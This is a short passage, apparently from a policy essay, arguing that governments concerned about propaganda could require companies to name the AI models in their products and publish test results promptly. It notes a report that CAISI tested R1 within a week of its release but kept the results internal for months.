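Governments that worry about propaganda have cheaper and more direct remedies, such as requiring companies to name the models in their products and publishing test results promptly. A former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department, who also wrote the CNAS article, writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.
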